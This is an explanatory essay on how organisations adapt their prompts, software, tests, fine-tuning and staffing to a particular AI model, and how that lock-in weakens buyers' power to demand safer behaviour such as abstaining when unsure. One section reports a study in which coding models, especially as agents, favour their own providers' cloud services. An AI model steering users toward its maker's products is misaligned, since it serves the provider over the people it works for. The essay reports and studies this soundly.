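# How adapting work to current AI models affects buyers' power to demand safer ones

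## What lock-in, adaptation and buyer leverage mean

Organisations that build their work on an AI model tend to adapt that work to the way the model behaves. Economists call it lock-in when a customer wants to change supplier but finds the move too expensive. In AI, lock-in raises the question of whether a business that has adapted to one model can still insist that the model behave more safely.

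A hypothetical insurance company's claims office uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to decide whether a policy covers a reported loss. The model always returns an answer, even when the policy wording is unclear or a document is missing. So the office's programmers write software with only two outcomes, covered and not covered, and supervisors draw up a checklist for reviewing answers that doesn't include what to do when there is none. The manager sees that every claim is processed the same day and lets the team of senior adjusters, who used to handle the doubtful cases, shrink from twelve people to three. A year later, an audit finds that the model was guessing in many of those cases, and the office decides it wants a model that admits when it does not know. Its supplier may not offer one. Even if it does, the office's software cannot record "I don't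 know" as an outcome, and only three senior adjusters remain to handle the doubtful cases that twelve used to handle.

Parts of this scenario already exist. In February the American insurer Travelers (2026) announced a voice assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that takes calls from customers reporting damage to a car. By June the assistant was working across the country, and OpenAI (2026) put the completion rate for claims made through it at 90%. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reported in January that Travelers had a third fewer people in its claim call centres and would merge four centres into two. That report came out before the assistant's launch and attributes the changes to automation in general, so it is not evidence that Travelers fitted its staff to one model. Travelers also lets callers reach a live specialist at any point, a fallback the invented office gave up.

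### The main terms

Co-adaptation occurs when an organisation changes its work to suit a model while the organisation or the supplier changes the model or its settings to suit the work. The idea is older than language models. Mackay (1990), in *Users and Customizable Software*, applied it to people who tailor their email and workstation software and whose habits the software then shapes. In the claims office, the prompts (the written instructions to the model) and the harness (the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and limits) change to suit the work. The checklist and the staffing plan change to suit the model.

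*Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small real case. A university employee wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to question a log of staff-development spending through Microsoft Copilot. The log would pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once, so the employee wrote a script that condensed the raw data into short report files and set up a custom Copilot to read them. This made the tool work, but it also made the project more dependent on Copilot. The paper is one insider's account, and such an adaptation might be easy to drop if a later model could read the whole log. Research on mutual adaptation is also thin. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, only seven deal with people and systems adapting to each other, and in 23 neither adapts.

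A switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to replace one supplier or model with another, beyond the price of the new one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again for a new one, such as the time it takes to learn a software package. For AI, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history, connections to other programs with their credentials and access policies, prompt libraries, and test suites tuned to one model's behaviour. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff. Switching is still possible. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese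 rival.

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early choices, which may not have been the best ones. It concerns how a buyer came to face today's switching cost. Two claims offices could see the same models and prices this year and choose differently only because one started with a model that guessed and the other with a model that didn't. Economists disagree about how often path dependence leaves a whole market with an inferior product. Early choices also tend to be ill-informed. Mackay interviewed 51 staff members of Project Athena, a computing programme at MIT, and examined their customisation files. They customised most when they had just joined and knew least about the software, and they often borrowed files that hardly anyone had evaluated.

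Safer behaviour here means conduct that a buyer might demand of a model. The claims office wants the model to abstain when it does not know the answer. It might also demand that the model never approve a payment above its authorised limit, and that the log of each case list only the checks the model ran. A more cautious model is not necessarily safer in this sense. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a retailer whose customer-service chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's maker treats those topics as off limits. The retailer would have good reason to want fewer such refusals, and an insurer would likewise object to a model that abstained on nine claims out of ten.

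Buyer leverage is a buyer's ability to get a supplier to change its product, whether by threatening to leave, by complaining or by contract. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, point out that when switching costs are high, buyer and seller are trading a stream of products over years, but their contracts often cover only the present. An office that signed up for access to a model probably has nothing in writing about how next year's version should handle doubt. According to Hopkins and colleagues, model suppliers can also hold buyers to non-negotiable terms, though large enterprise customers have real influence. A supplier may therefore listen to a large insurer but offer a small one only standard terms, regardless of either's switching costs.

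### The argument in five claims

The worry that adapting work to current AI models will take away buyers' power to demand safer ones depends on a series of claims. Each can be tested separately, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. Organisations fit their work to the particular model they use. If most prompts, software and checks worked equally well with any good model, the argument would end here.
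2. The fitting is costly to undo. The relevant evidence is what happened in real migrations: how long they took, how much the buyer had to rewrite, what broke.
3. Buyers recognise the need for safer behaviour late, after they have done most of the fitting. Early tenders and contracts that already asked for abstention or truthful logs would count against this.
4. The cost of undoing the fitting weakens the buyer's threat to leave. If so, customers who could leave easily should get changes that captive customers ask for in vain.
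5. Suppliers therefore supply less safety than they otherwise would. This is the hardest to check, since nobody can observe the same market without the lock-in.

A chain of claims like this is weaker than it sounds. If each of the five claims has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, and most of the claims are matters of degree. For example, a buyer's threat to leave can lose some of its force but still have some effect.

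Older research on factories and offices gives some support to the early part of the chain. According to *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, firms make a burst of adjustments when they first use a new technology, and the effort drops sharply after a few months. By then the technology and the habits around it have become standard procedure. A buyer who discovers a safety problem in the second year would do so after that burst. But the same research found later spurts of adjustment, when users returned to problems they had left unsolved, so the habits were not permanent.

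The closest thing to a worked-out theory of the last two claims is Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026). In their mathematical model, a buyer with high switching costs spends less on monitoring, because evidence of harm is of little use to a customer who cannot act on it. The supplier expects this and does less to reduce harm. Burnat and Davidson call lock-in an amplifier and not a necessary cause, because suppliers may do too little even at moderate switching costs when outsiders have trouble detecting harm. They have not fitted the model to data from any market. Suppliers also have reasons to make AI models safer that do not depend on existing customers, including liability, regulation and the wish to win new customers.

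### Supplier lock-in and behaviour lock-in

"Lock-in" covers two obstacles that are easily confused. Supplier lock-in means that switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Behaviour lock-in means that a buyer's processes depend on how a model behaves now, so even an improvement from the same supplier is costly to adopt.

The cost of changing supplier can differ greatly from the cost of adapting to a model that abstains. Suppose changing supplier would cost the claims office $200,000 in legal work, security reviews and new connections between programs, while making room for unanswered claims would cost $500,000, mostly for redesigning the software and rehiring adjusters. Moving to a rival whose model also answers everything then costs $200,000. Accepting an update from the present supplier that makes the model abstain costs $500,000, even without a new supplier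 or contract. Moving to a rival whose model abstains costs $700,000. A law that made moving between suppliers free would save the office $200,000 on a move, but the office would still have to spend $500,000 to handle a model that says "I don't know".

Mackay saw something close to behaviour lock-in at MIT. When software changed, people who had customised it liked to keep their environment the same, and would either rework the new version to resemble the old one or refuse to use it. These were individuals managing their own workstations. A company has managers who can order a change and budgets to pay for it, but it also has many more procedures that depend on the old behaviour.

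The two kinds of lock-in need different remedies. Against supplier lock-in, a buyer needs portability: common interfaces, prompts and records it can take away, and a credible option to re-tender the contract. To reduce behaviour lock-in, a buyer has to change its own operation. The claims office would have to add a third outcome to its software, keep enough adjusters to handle the cases that receive it, and rewrite any test that scores an abstention as an error. These changes would achieve nothing if no supplier offered a model that abstains. Burnat and Davidson's model covers only supplier lock-in. In it, a reduction in harm always leaves the buyer better off, so it cannot represent a customer whose process breaks when the AI model becomes more careful.

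*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives some evidence of how often each obstacle could arise. According to survey figures it cites, 11% of enterprise teams changed model supplier in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Businesses therefore mostly get new model behaviour from their existing suppliers. The low switching rate does not prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. The high upgrade rate suggests that adjusting to a new version is often manageable, but it does not show whether those upgrades changed anything the buyers' processes relied on.

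### How businesses obtain models

What it costs to leave also depends on how the model reached the buyer. There are four main routes.

With a hosted service, the model runs on its maker's computers, and the buyer's software sends requests to it over the internet through an interface called an API. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access this way. Redirecting the requests to another maker may take only modest changes to the code. But the maker decides when to release new versions and withdraw old ones. Buyers can often keep an application on one version, which is called version pinning, but only until the maker retires it.

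A business can also get models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and offers models, often from several makers. Switching models within the platform can spare the buyer a new contract and a new security review. Leaving the platform takes more work, because the buyer may also have to move its analytics, developer tools and data.

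Some makers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model. LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen are well-known families of such models. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) describes the trade-off between hosted services, which give easy access to the strongest models at a price that rises quickly with use, and running a model in-house, which requires investment in infrastructure. No one else can alter or withdraw a copy on the buyer's own machines, so to make it safer the buyer must retrain it, build limits around it or adopt a later release. Any process that depends on the old behaviour remains as hard to change as before.

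Finally, the model may come inside other software, such as a claims-handling package or an office suite. The consultancy Deloitte reports that one aerospace and defence executive intends to buy AI from the vendors of core business software instead of from the model makers. Sometimes the buyer makes no decision. Hopkins and colleagues note that customers could not opt out when Google built its AI features into its Workspace business plans in January 2025 and raised the price.

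*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that this last route is the hardest for a buyer to leave, because it involves years of customisation, staff training and vendor-specific procedures. It argues that buyers who use a model's API can switch more easily, since several makers offer comparable models and the buyer's code remains portable. Hopkins and colleagues warn, however, that an application built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another. The two positions are compatible, because code that can be connected to a new model in an afternoon may still rely on many small assumptions about how the old one answered.

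Buyers of packaged software also have to demand safer behaviour indirectly, through the vendor. They may not know which model the product uses, and an update to that model can introduce new errors without their knowledge and without any way for them to reverse the change. A claims office using such software would have to ask its vendor to raise the problem with the model maker, because the office has no contract with the model maker itself.

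## How organisations build their work around a model's habits

Organisations mostly come to depend on a model's quirks without deciding to, as their staff fix faults one at a time. These fixes accumulate in prompts, code, tests and staff knowledge. In the hypothetical claims office, each fix would look sensible at the time.

### The layers of adaptation

The prompt usually changes first, since anyone can edit it. Suppose an insurance office starts with a short instruction to read the policy and the claim and decide whether the policy covers the loss. The model confuses flood damage with burst pipes, so an adjuster adds a sentence explaining the difference. The model also hedges on almost every claim, so a programmer adds "always give a definite answer". Six months later the prompt is forty lines long, and nobody remembers which fault each line was meant to correct. Deleting a line could cause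 trouble and has no visible benefit, so they all stay. Most are harmless when the office moves to a newer model, but the instruction to give a definite answer can make that model guess even when it recognises that a claim is doubtful.

The office also needs code that turns the model's answer into an entry in the claims system. If the model adds a friendly sentence or two to its decision, a programmer writes code that discards everything except "covered" or "not covered". Many suppliers now let buyers specify the exact structure of an answer, so this clean-up matters less than it did. But if the buyer's specification allows only those two values, the model returns one of them however unclear the policy is. Nobody notices, because every claim still gets an entry and no error is logged.

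The rest of the harness contains similar decisions. If a model loses track of long documents, engineers feed them to it in pieces, and if it is bad at sums, they give it a calculator. Because models sometimes return garbage, the harness might repeat the question whenever the reply is neither "covered" nor "not covered". That rule is reasonable for the old model, but if a better model replied "I don't know", the harness would treat the reply as garbage and ask again until the model guessed. An engineer who looked only at the final results might conclude that the new model abstains no more often than the old one.

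Careful teams also keep a test suite, a set of past cases with known answers, and run it before every change. Suppose the office has 1,000 test claims, the current model gets 940 right and 60 wrong, and management sets the pass mark at 94%. A new model decides 920 claims, gets 911 right, and abstains on the other 80. It makes nine wrong decisions instead of 60, but it scores 91.1% and fails. The office might still prefer the old model, since an adjuster would have to handle the 80 abstentions. But the pass mark rules out the new model without anyone weighing that trade-off, and people rarely reread a test suite that has worked for a year.

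When prompts can't give a model the specialist knowledge or house style they need, some buyers fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own work. The buyer can reuse the examples with another model but generally can't transfer the changes to the weights, so switching means repeating the training and testing. If a claims office trains a model on 10,000 old claims that adjusters marked either covered or not covered, it also trains the model to always choose one of the two, and nobody will find that habit by reading the prompt or the code.

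Staff also adapt to the model. After a few hundred claims, reviewers know that it handles cracked windscreens well but often gets water damage wrong when two insurers are involved. They approve the windscreen claims with little checking and read the water claims closely. This is a good use of their time, but what they've learned probably isn't in any manual, and it is about one model's mistakes. A replacement that makes fewer mistakes overall might make them in the windscreen claims.

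Approvals probably take the longest to change. The security team checks where customers' data goes, lawyers read the terms, and in some industries a regulator or risk committee wants evidence of how the system performs. These checks address general uncertainty about the model more than any particular quirk. But the evidence covers one version in one setting, so a new version can require a new review even when it is safer. People who use the model every day may forget about the approval because another department holds it.

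Some of what the office builds doesn't tie it to one model. It would need the link to its claims database and the scanned policies whichever model it used, and a good test suite makes it easier to try a rival model.

### Dependence on behaviour that nobody promised

Software engineers call part of this pattern Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. According to Google's book on its own engineering practice, once an API has enough users, it no longer matters what its makers promised, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

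The book's example is a hash table, a common way of storing items so that a program can find them quickly. A programmer who puts in apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant may get them back with durian first and banana last. Most programmers know not to rely on the order, but some write code that does, and then nobody can improve the hash table without breaking their programs. Designers of some programming languages tried to prevent this by randomising the order. Other programmers then used it as a crude source of random numbers, so removing the randomness would break their programs too.

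Engineers can come to depend on how software currently behaves even when its makers warn that it will change. *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, an article from the Google team that maintains the shared code library Abseil, describes a hash function called GoodFastHash. Its makers intended to change the algorithm from time to time and said so in a comment. Over the years, other engineers still wrote tests that relied on the order it produced and designed working systems that needed its results to stay the same. This held back improvements to the function's speed and quality.

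Language models are an extreme case because suppliers promise so little about how they will behave. An API's documentation explains how to send a request and the format of the reply, but it doesn't usually commit the supplier to how readily the model guesses when a document is missing, which is the behaviour the claims office has built on. A model's wording changes between runs, like the shuffled hash order, so a sensible programmer won't rely on exact sentences. But a model's habit of nearly always returning some answer is predictable enough to build on.

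Hyrum's law is a rule of thumb drawn from a company with an enormous amount of code. It concerns what somebody will depend on, so most users may depend on none of the behaviours that ought to change. That may not help a supplier with thousands of business customers, since any change to a shared model could break something for one of them. An individual buyer needs to know which behaviours its own process relies on. It can look for them, or change the model and see what breaks.

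### Fixes that turn improvements into errors

A buyer that corrects for a model's errors can end up worse off when the supplier removes them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem, drawing on experience at Google. When an organisation has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, the quick solution is to train a small second model that adjusts the first model's output. Engineers then can't judge an improvement to the first model without considering the second. If they stack further corrections on top, they create a "correction cascade", which can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

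Suppose the claims office also uses its model to estimate repair costs, and the estimates are 20% too high. A programmer adds a rule that cuts every estimate by a sixth. For a $6,000 repair, the model estimates $7,200 and the rule brings this down to $6,000. After the supplier fixes the model, it estimates $6,000, but the rule cuts this to $5,000. The office now underpays its customer, so the accurate model leads to worse payouts than the faulty one did.

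The fix is simple if somebody remembers the rule, but harder if another department makes the correction. Sculley and colleagues warn about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the people who run the model knowing. The office's finance team might take the model's raw estimates from a log to work out how much money to hold in reserve, and correct for the 20% itself. The claims team could then delete its rule and adopt the accurate model without ever learning that the reserves were now too low.

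Sculley and colleagues also describe "glue code", which moves data into and out of a ready-made package. They suggest that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. This code tends to tie the system to one package's peculiarities, which can make testing alternatives prohibitively expensive. They recommend putting a common interface between the package and the rest of the system. This makes it easier to connect a different model, but it wouldn't help with the repair estimates, since the rule would cut the new model's figures too. They also discuss an equivalent of version pinning, but the pinned version can become outdated, and maintaining several versions costs money.

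The paper predates today's language models and doesn't measure how often deadlock occurs. With a language model, the correction may be a sentence in the prompt or a few lines of code, which takes minutes to delete but longer to find.

### When organisations adapt, and when they stop

Well before language models, researchers studied how long such fixes remain open to revision. *Implementation as mutual adaptation of technology and organization* (Leonard-Barton, 1988) described co-adaptation as "mutual adaptation" two years before Mackay's study. *The role of process innovation and adaptation in attaining strategic technological capability* (Leonard-Barton, 1991) added that the more a firm stands to gain from a new system, the more organisational change it should expect. If this holds for AI, the most valuable uses of a model will also be the hardest to separate from it.

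Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, found that three manufacturing and service organisations adapted technology in an early burst and later spurts, not gradually as much of the research on innovation had assumed. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* also reports this pattern. Tyre and Orlikowski called the early period a "window of opportunity". Once it closed, the technology and the work around it tended to "congeal", often with problems still unsolved, until something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. Several leading Japanese firms showed the same uneven pattern, but their managers deliberately exploited it.

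Knowing about a problem may not be enough to restart the process. *Time to Change* combines field studies of three technology-intensive organisations where people were well aware of the problems but had not solved them. In each case, change came only after an event disrupted the daily rhythm of work. For the claims office, that event might be the audit, or the retirement of its model version, since the team would then have to revisit its prompts and tests anyway. But a retirement has a deadline, and a hurried team may settle for getting the old results out of the new model.

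By contrast, Orlikowski's later study *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, as summarised on AcaWiki, found that people at one firm kept changing how they worked, often in ways nobody had anticipated at earlier stages. Orlikowski thought the details were specific to that firm but the process of continual adjustment was probably general.

These studies cover only a handful of organisations. The window is probably less important for AI, because model versions change more often than most factory equipment. Google's book gives three reasons why a long-lived project's first upgrade is so painful: the code contains more hidden assumptions, the engineers have little experience of upgrading, and several years of changes often arrive at once. Some companies then decide never to upgrade again. A business that takes a new model version every few months gets regular practice, and its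 engineers have less time to forget why they wrote each fix. The likely exceptions are layers that nobody has to open during an upgrade. For example, the claims office could change models four times without changing its two-outcome claims system or rehiring any adjusters.

### Skills that people stop using

An organisation can also lose skills as it adapts to a model. When the model decides every insurance claim, the remaining adjusters get less practice at deciding claims themselves.

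A study of colonoscopies suggests that this kind of loss can happen quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. It compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors' adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer), fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports that the link with AI exposure persisted in an analysis that included sex and age. The odds of detection were 31% lower after exposure.

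The study's design can't show that the AI caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the procedures weren't randomly assigned, so the season, a trend over time or a different mix of patients might explain the result. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed likely to have growths, the unassisted examinations would have had fewer growths to find. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the study involved a single AI system and highly experienced doctors. The study therefore shows little about novices, who might lose less skill because they have less of it, or might never acquire it.

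Even if the effect is real, it doesn't tie a hospital to one supplier, because a rival's detection software might work as well. It could still weaken a buyer's bargaining position on safety, because an organisation whose staff can no longer do the work unaided can't credibly threaten to switch the model off until the supplier fixes it. A model that abstains also passes the hardest cases to people who have had little recent practice with them. Experts cited by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of performance. For the claims office, that would mean having adjusters decide some claims before they see the model's answer.

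### Coding models that favour their own providers

Organisations increasingly use models to write their software, and those models often choose which outside services the software will rely on. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour services from companies they are affiliated with, using 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or converting speech to text, for which several cloud providers sell comparable services. Ten of the 13 models had ties to one of five provider groups: Google, Microsoft/OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. A model might pick Amazon's storage simply because it is popular, so the study measured how much more often each affiliated model chose its own provider than the controls chose that same provider.

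When the models wrote code from a single prompt, six of the ten favoured their own provider by a statistically significant margin. The largest margin was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Margins were generally larger when the models worked as agents, building a ten-file project in several steps. They were 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Amazon's Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the controls did when given a single prompt, but as an agent it favoured Google by 16.3 points. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't consistently reduce the bias.

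A model's first choice of provider also tended to carry over into later files. In each project, four of the later files did jobs that didn't depend technically on the first file's provider, such as translation in a project that began with messaging. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had picked Google in the first file, Google's average share of the later files was 90.3%. Some of this could be ordinary consistency, or Google might have suited the whole project. The researchers therefore compared the affiliated models with control models that had started the same task with the same provider. Four of the five models they could compare stuck with their own provider significantly more than the controls did, by 30 to 47 points. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly differed from the controls.

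Catal and colleagues measured generated code, but did not follow any company that used it or estimate the cost of moving it. They draw no conclusion about why the models behave this way, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results show how a business could drift towards one provider's services without anyone there choosing them. This would add to supplier lock-in, but it wouldn't make the business depend on how its model handles doubt. A developer can also counter the drift. When the researchers fixed the provider for the first file, later files largely followed that choice, though more strongly when it was the model's own provider.

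### BCG's "cognitive lock-in"

The consultancy BCG argues more broadly that a company can embed its data, rules and ways of deciding so deeply in a model or platform that replacing either becomes prohibitively difficult. It calls this "cognitive lock-in". Older business software also forced companies to change their procedures, but BCG thinks AI goes further because it shapes how a company thinks. In BCG's view, warning signs include a team that can't explain its decisions because it relies on the model's reasoning, and a strategy built around what the model does well instead of what the business needs. Running an open-weight model doesn't necessarily help, since the company may come to depend on one trained version, its tuning process or the team that operates it.

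The evidence for this is slight. BCG refers to conversations with chief executives and describes an unnamed entertainment group, retailer and beauty company. All three illustrate BCG's remedy, a layer of knowledge and rules that the company owns and can use with different models. None is an example of a company that tried and failed to switch models. BCG gives no figures for how common the condition is, and as a consultancy it has a commercial interest in problems companies might pay it to solve.

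BCG reports that well-informed chief executives now often ask whether they are committing too much, too soon to a single platform, which suggests that some buyers expect supplier lock-in.

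## What replacing a model costs and how often buyers do it

When a model version nears retirement, every business that built on it has to switch, including those that would rather stay. These forced switches are useful evidence of what it costs to undo adaptation, because buyers who switch voluntarily are mostly those who expected it to be worth the trouble. Verint Systems, an American company that makes software for customer-service centres, has published a detailed account of a forced switch.

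### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint moved a question-answering service off Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The service mainly helps call-centre staff while they deal with customers. It handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions and had been in commercial use for more than two years. Software finds documents relevant to a question, and the model writes an answer from those documents alone. The model must return the answer in XML, a format that labels each part of a text so that other software can read it. One label marks questions the model can't answer, so Verint already had a way to record "I don't know", which the hypothetical claims office lacked.

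Verint sells more than a dozen products that use language models, and it has had to replace retired models roughly once a year. Its team therefore wrote a procedure it could reuse:

1. List the models that have passed the company's internal vetting and fit its cost limits.
2. Drop any that struggle to produce the required output format.
3. Run the rest on test questions, count the "I don't know" answers, and compare correctness with the old model's.
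4. Drop any model that says "I don't know" significantly more often, takes significantly longer to respond, or is measurably less correct.
5. Check the style of the answers. If necessary, adjust the prompt and test again.
6. Choose models that between them cover every region and type of input, weighing price against quality.

Eleven models got through the first step. Vetting had already removed many others because of bias, licensing, where customers' data would be stored, or the cost of hosting them outside the United States. The format test then removed two open-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, before anyone had compared the quality of the models' answers. They couldn't consistently produce the XML, a format that suited Claude 3 Haiku. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but the team quickly fixed it by adding examples of correct output to the prompt.

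To measure correctness, the team used questions from HotpotQA, a public test set, and a small set of Verint's own customer-service questions. Another language model graded the answers, and three people judged a sample of them independently of the grader. On Verint's questions, the grader passed about 90% of the answers that the people considered correct, but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before grading, it has a 71% chance of being right after a pass (0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375)) and a 13% chance after a fail. Correcting for the grader's errors therefore shrinks a ten-point gap between two models' raw scores to less than six points. The team repeated this calculation with many plausible error rates for the grader, which gave a range for each difference between models.

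Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for when the service has to process files. The changes in correctness below are relative to Claude 3 Haiku, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen3-32B | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, Verint's questions | baseline | +9.8 points (4.2 to 16.2) | +4.9 points (0.2 to 10.1) |
| Correctness, HotpotQA | baseline | +6.4 points (2.7 to 10.3) | +4.8 points (0.7 to 9.0) |
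| "I don't know", Verint's questions | 11.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| "I don't know", HotpotQA | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Anthropic's newer model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, ranked best for correctness. But it was in the highest price tier and available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint compared, while Qwen3-32B was in the lowest tier and available in all four. Verint therefore left a supplier whose newer model gave better answers, which a strongly locked-in buyer wouldn't have done. It helped that Verint often uses models hosted by cloud platforms, so it could change the model's maker without necessarily changing its cloud contract.

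The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to judge. On Verint's own questions, it was fewer than ten answers. The fall is an improvement if the documents contained what the caller needed and a loss otherwise. Casey and colleagues prefer an "I don't know" to a confident error, and their correctness test would catch a model that often guessed wrongly. But the fourth step only rules out models that abstain significantly more than the old one, not those that abstain much less. A buyer who wanted more abstention would have to rewrite that step before looking for a new model.

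The team also tested whether the prompt, which Verint had tuned for Claude 3 Haiku, was lowering the new models' scores. For Nova 2 Lite, they rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice, ran it through Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser, and used a program that tests many prompts to find a better one. No version clearly beat the original on both sets of questions. A handwritten version with the key instructions in capitals scored slightly higher on both, but the difference was within the margin of error. The version from Amazon's optimiser scored 3.3 points lower on correctness on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well across models".

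This is evidence against strong lock-in, at least for prompts. The experiment also suggests rewording a prompt can change how often a model abstains. With the two prompts from the search program, Nova 2 Lite answered "I don't know" to about 7% of Verint's questions instead of 2%, and made fewer errors. But correctness did not improve on HotpotQA, so a buyer couldn't assume the same wording would work elsewhere.

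Verint's service was probably easier to move than many others. It answers questions using documents it is given, whereas an agent that issues refunds through a dozen internal systems could break in more places. The tests were small and in English only, and they measured the quality of the answers but not the staff time the move took. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that more intensive work on the prompt might have produced a better one.

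### How long other companies needed

In October 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

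In 55% of the swaps, the new model did as well as the old one or better. In the other 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the original model. VentureBeat reported these two outcomes together, although they mean different things for lock-in. Of these companies, only those that reworked their applications switched models, and they paid a switching cost to do so.

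If the survey is representative, about 47 of every 100 companies of this size swapped a model during the year. Of those 47, about 33 took weeks or longer, and about 6 did it with almost no effort. About 21 of the 47 had to rework the application or switch back to the old model.

Such figures probably have wide margins of error. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes VentureBeat's August research on agent platforms, which included 162 enterprises that named a main platform. The October sample may have been larger or smaller, but if it was about that size, roughly 76 respondents' companies had swapped a model, and chance alone could put the 70% figure off by ten points in either direction. A news site's survey also tends to reach people with a particular interest in AI, and they may not know exactly how long another team's project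 took.

We can't work out the average cost of switching from the survey either, because companies that decided a swap would be too expensive aren't among those that swapped. VentureBeat did not ask why companies changed models or which parts they had to rework. Its question covered upgrades from the same supplier as well as moves to a rival, which probably explains why 47% had swapped a model while only 11% of teams in the figures from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* had changed supplier.

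Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new model may behave differently. Kus expects the choice of harness to affect results more than the choice among the leading models, and Box now tests models and harnesses together. Ren Zhang, who heads AI products at PayPal, told VentureBeat that the company had changed the model in an application many times. When PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller model during internal testing, fine-tuning improved the agent's accuracy, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for every new model.

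Verint's experience is consistent with the survey. Its prompt carried over, but its team still had to vet models, build a reliable grader, check answers by hand and compare prices in each region. Much of the work of replacing a model may be checking whether anything has broken, even when very little has.

### Consumers who pay by card

Individual subscribers seem to have little trouble leaving. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) tracks payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in American credit and debit card records, which cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. The main analysis uses 82 million of those consumers, because it includes only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). By April 2026, about 2.9% of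 consumers were paying for at least one of the four services.

Depending on the provider, between 20% and 45% of people paying at the start of a year were still paying the same provider a year later. Switching rose around major model releases. Egan and colleagues also used a mathematical model of consumers' choices to estimate how much people like AI in general and how much they like a particular provider. The general preference was much stronger, and people increasingly treated the services as substitutes. Paying for several services at once was common but had become less so as each service grew more capable.

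Some subscribers who left may have moved to a free version, which card records can't show, or given up on AI subscriptions, so low retention doesn't mean that all of them went to a rival. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), an article from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had all been growing, so one provider's new customers need not have come from another. Egan and colleagues disclose ties to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data. One of them is a paid consultant to Fiserv, though according to Nordqvist he states that the company did not direct the study.

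*Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) gives a median annual retention rate of 91% for business software alongside the consumer figures. Lisa notes that the two are not directly comparable. The business figure measures the share of revenue a software company keeps from existing customers, so losing ten small customers may barely affect it. It also covers business software in general, much of which is unrelated to language models.

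Consumers may have saved conversations and formed a few habits, but most haven't built business systems around a chatbot. Their behaviour shows that people who have adapted little can leave easily, as the theory of switching costs predicts. They might still help businesses indirectly, because OpenAI has a strong reason to respond to whatever makes subscribers leave. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of its revenue at the beginning of 2026. But if subscribers leave over price or a rival's better model, the pressure won't necessarily make any model safer.

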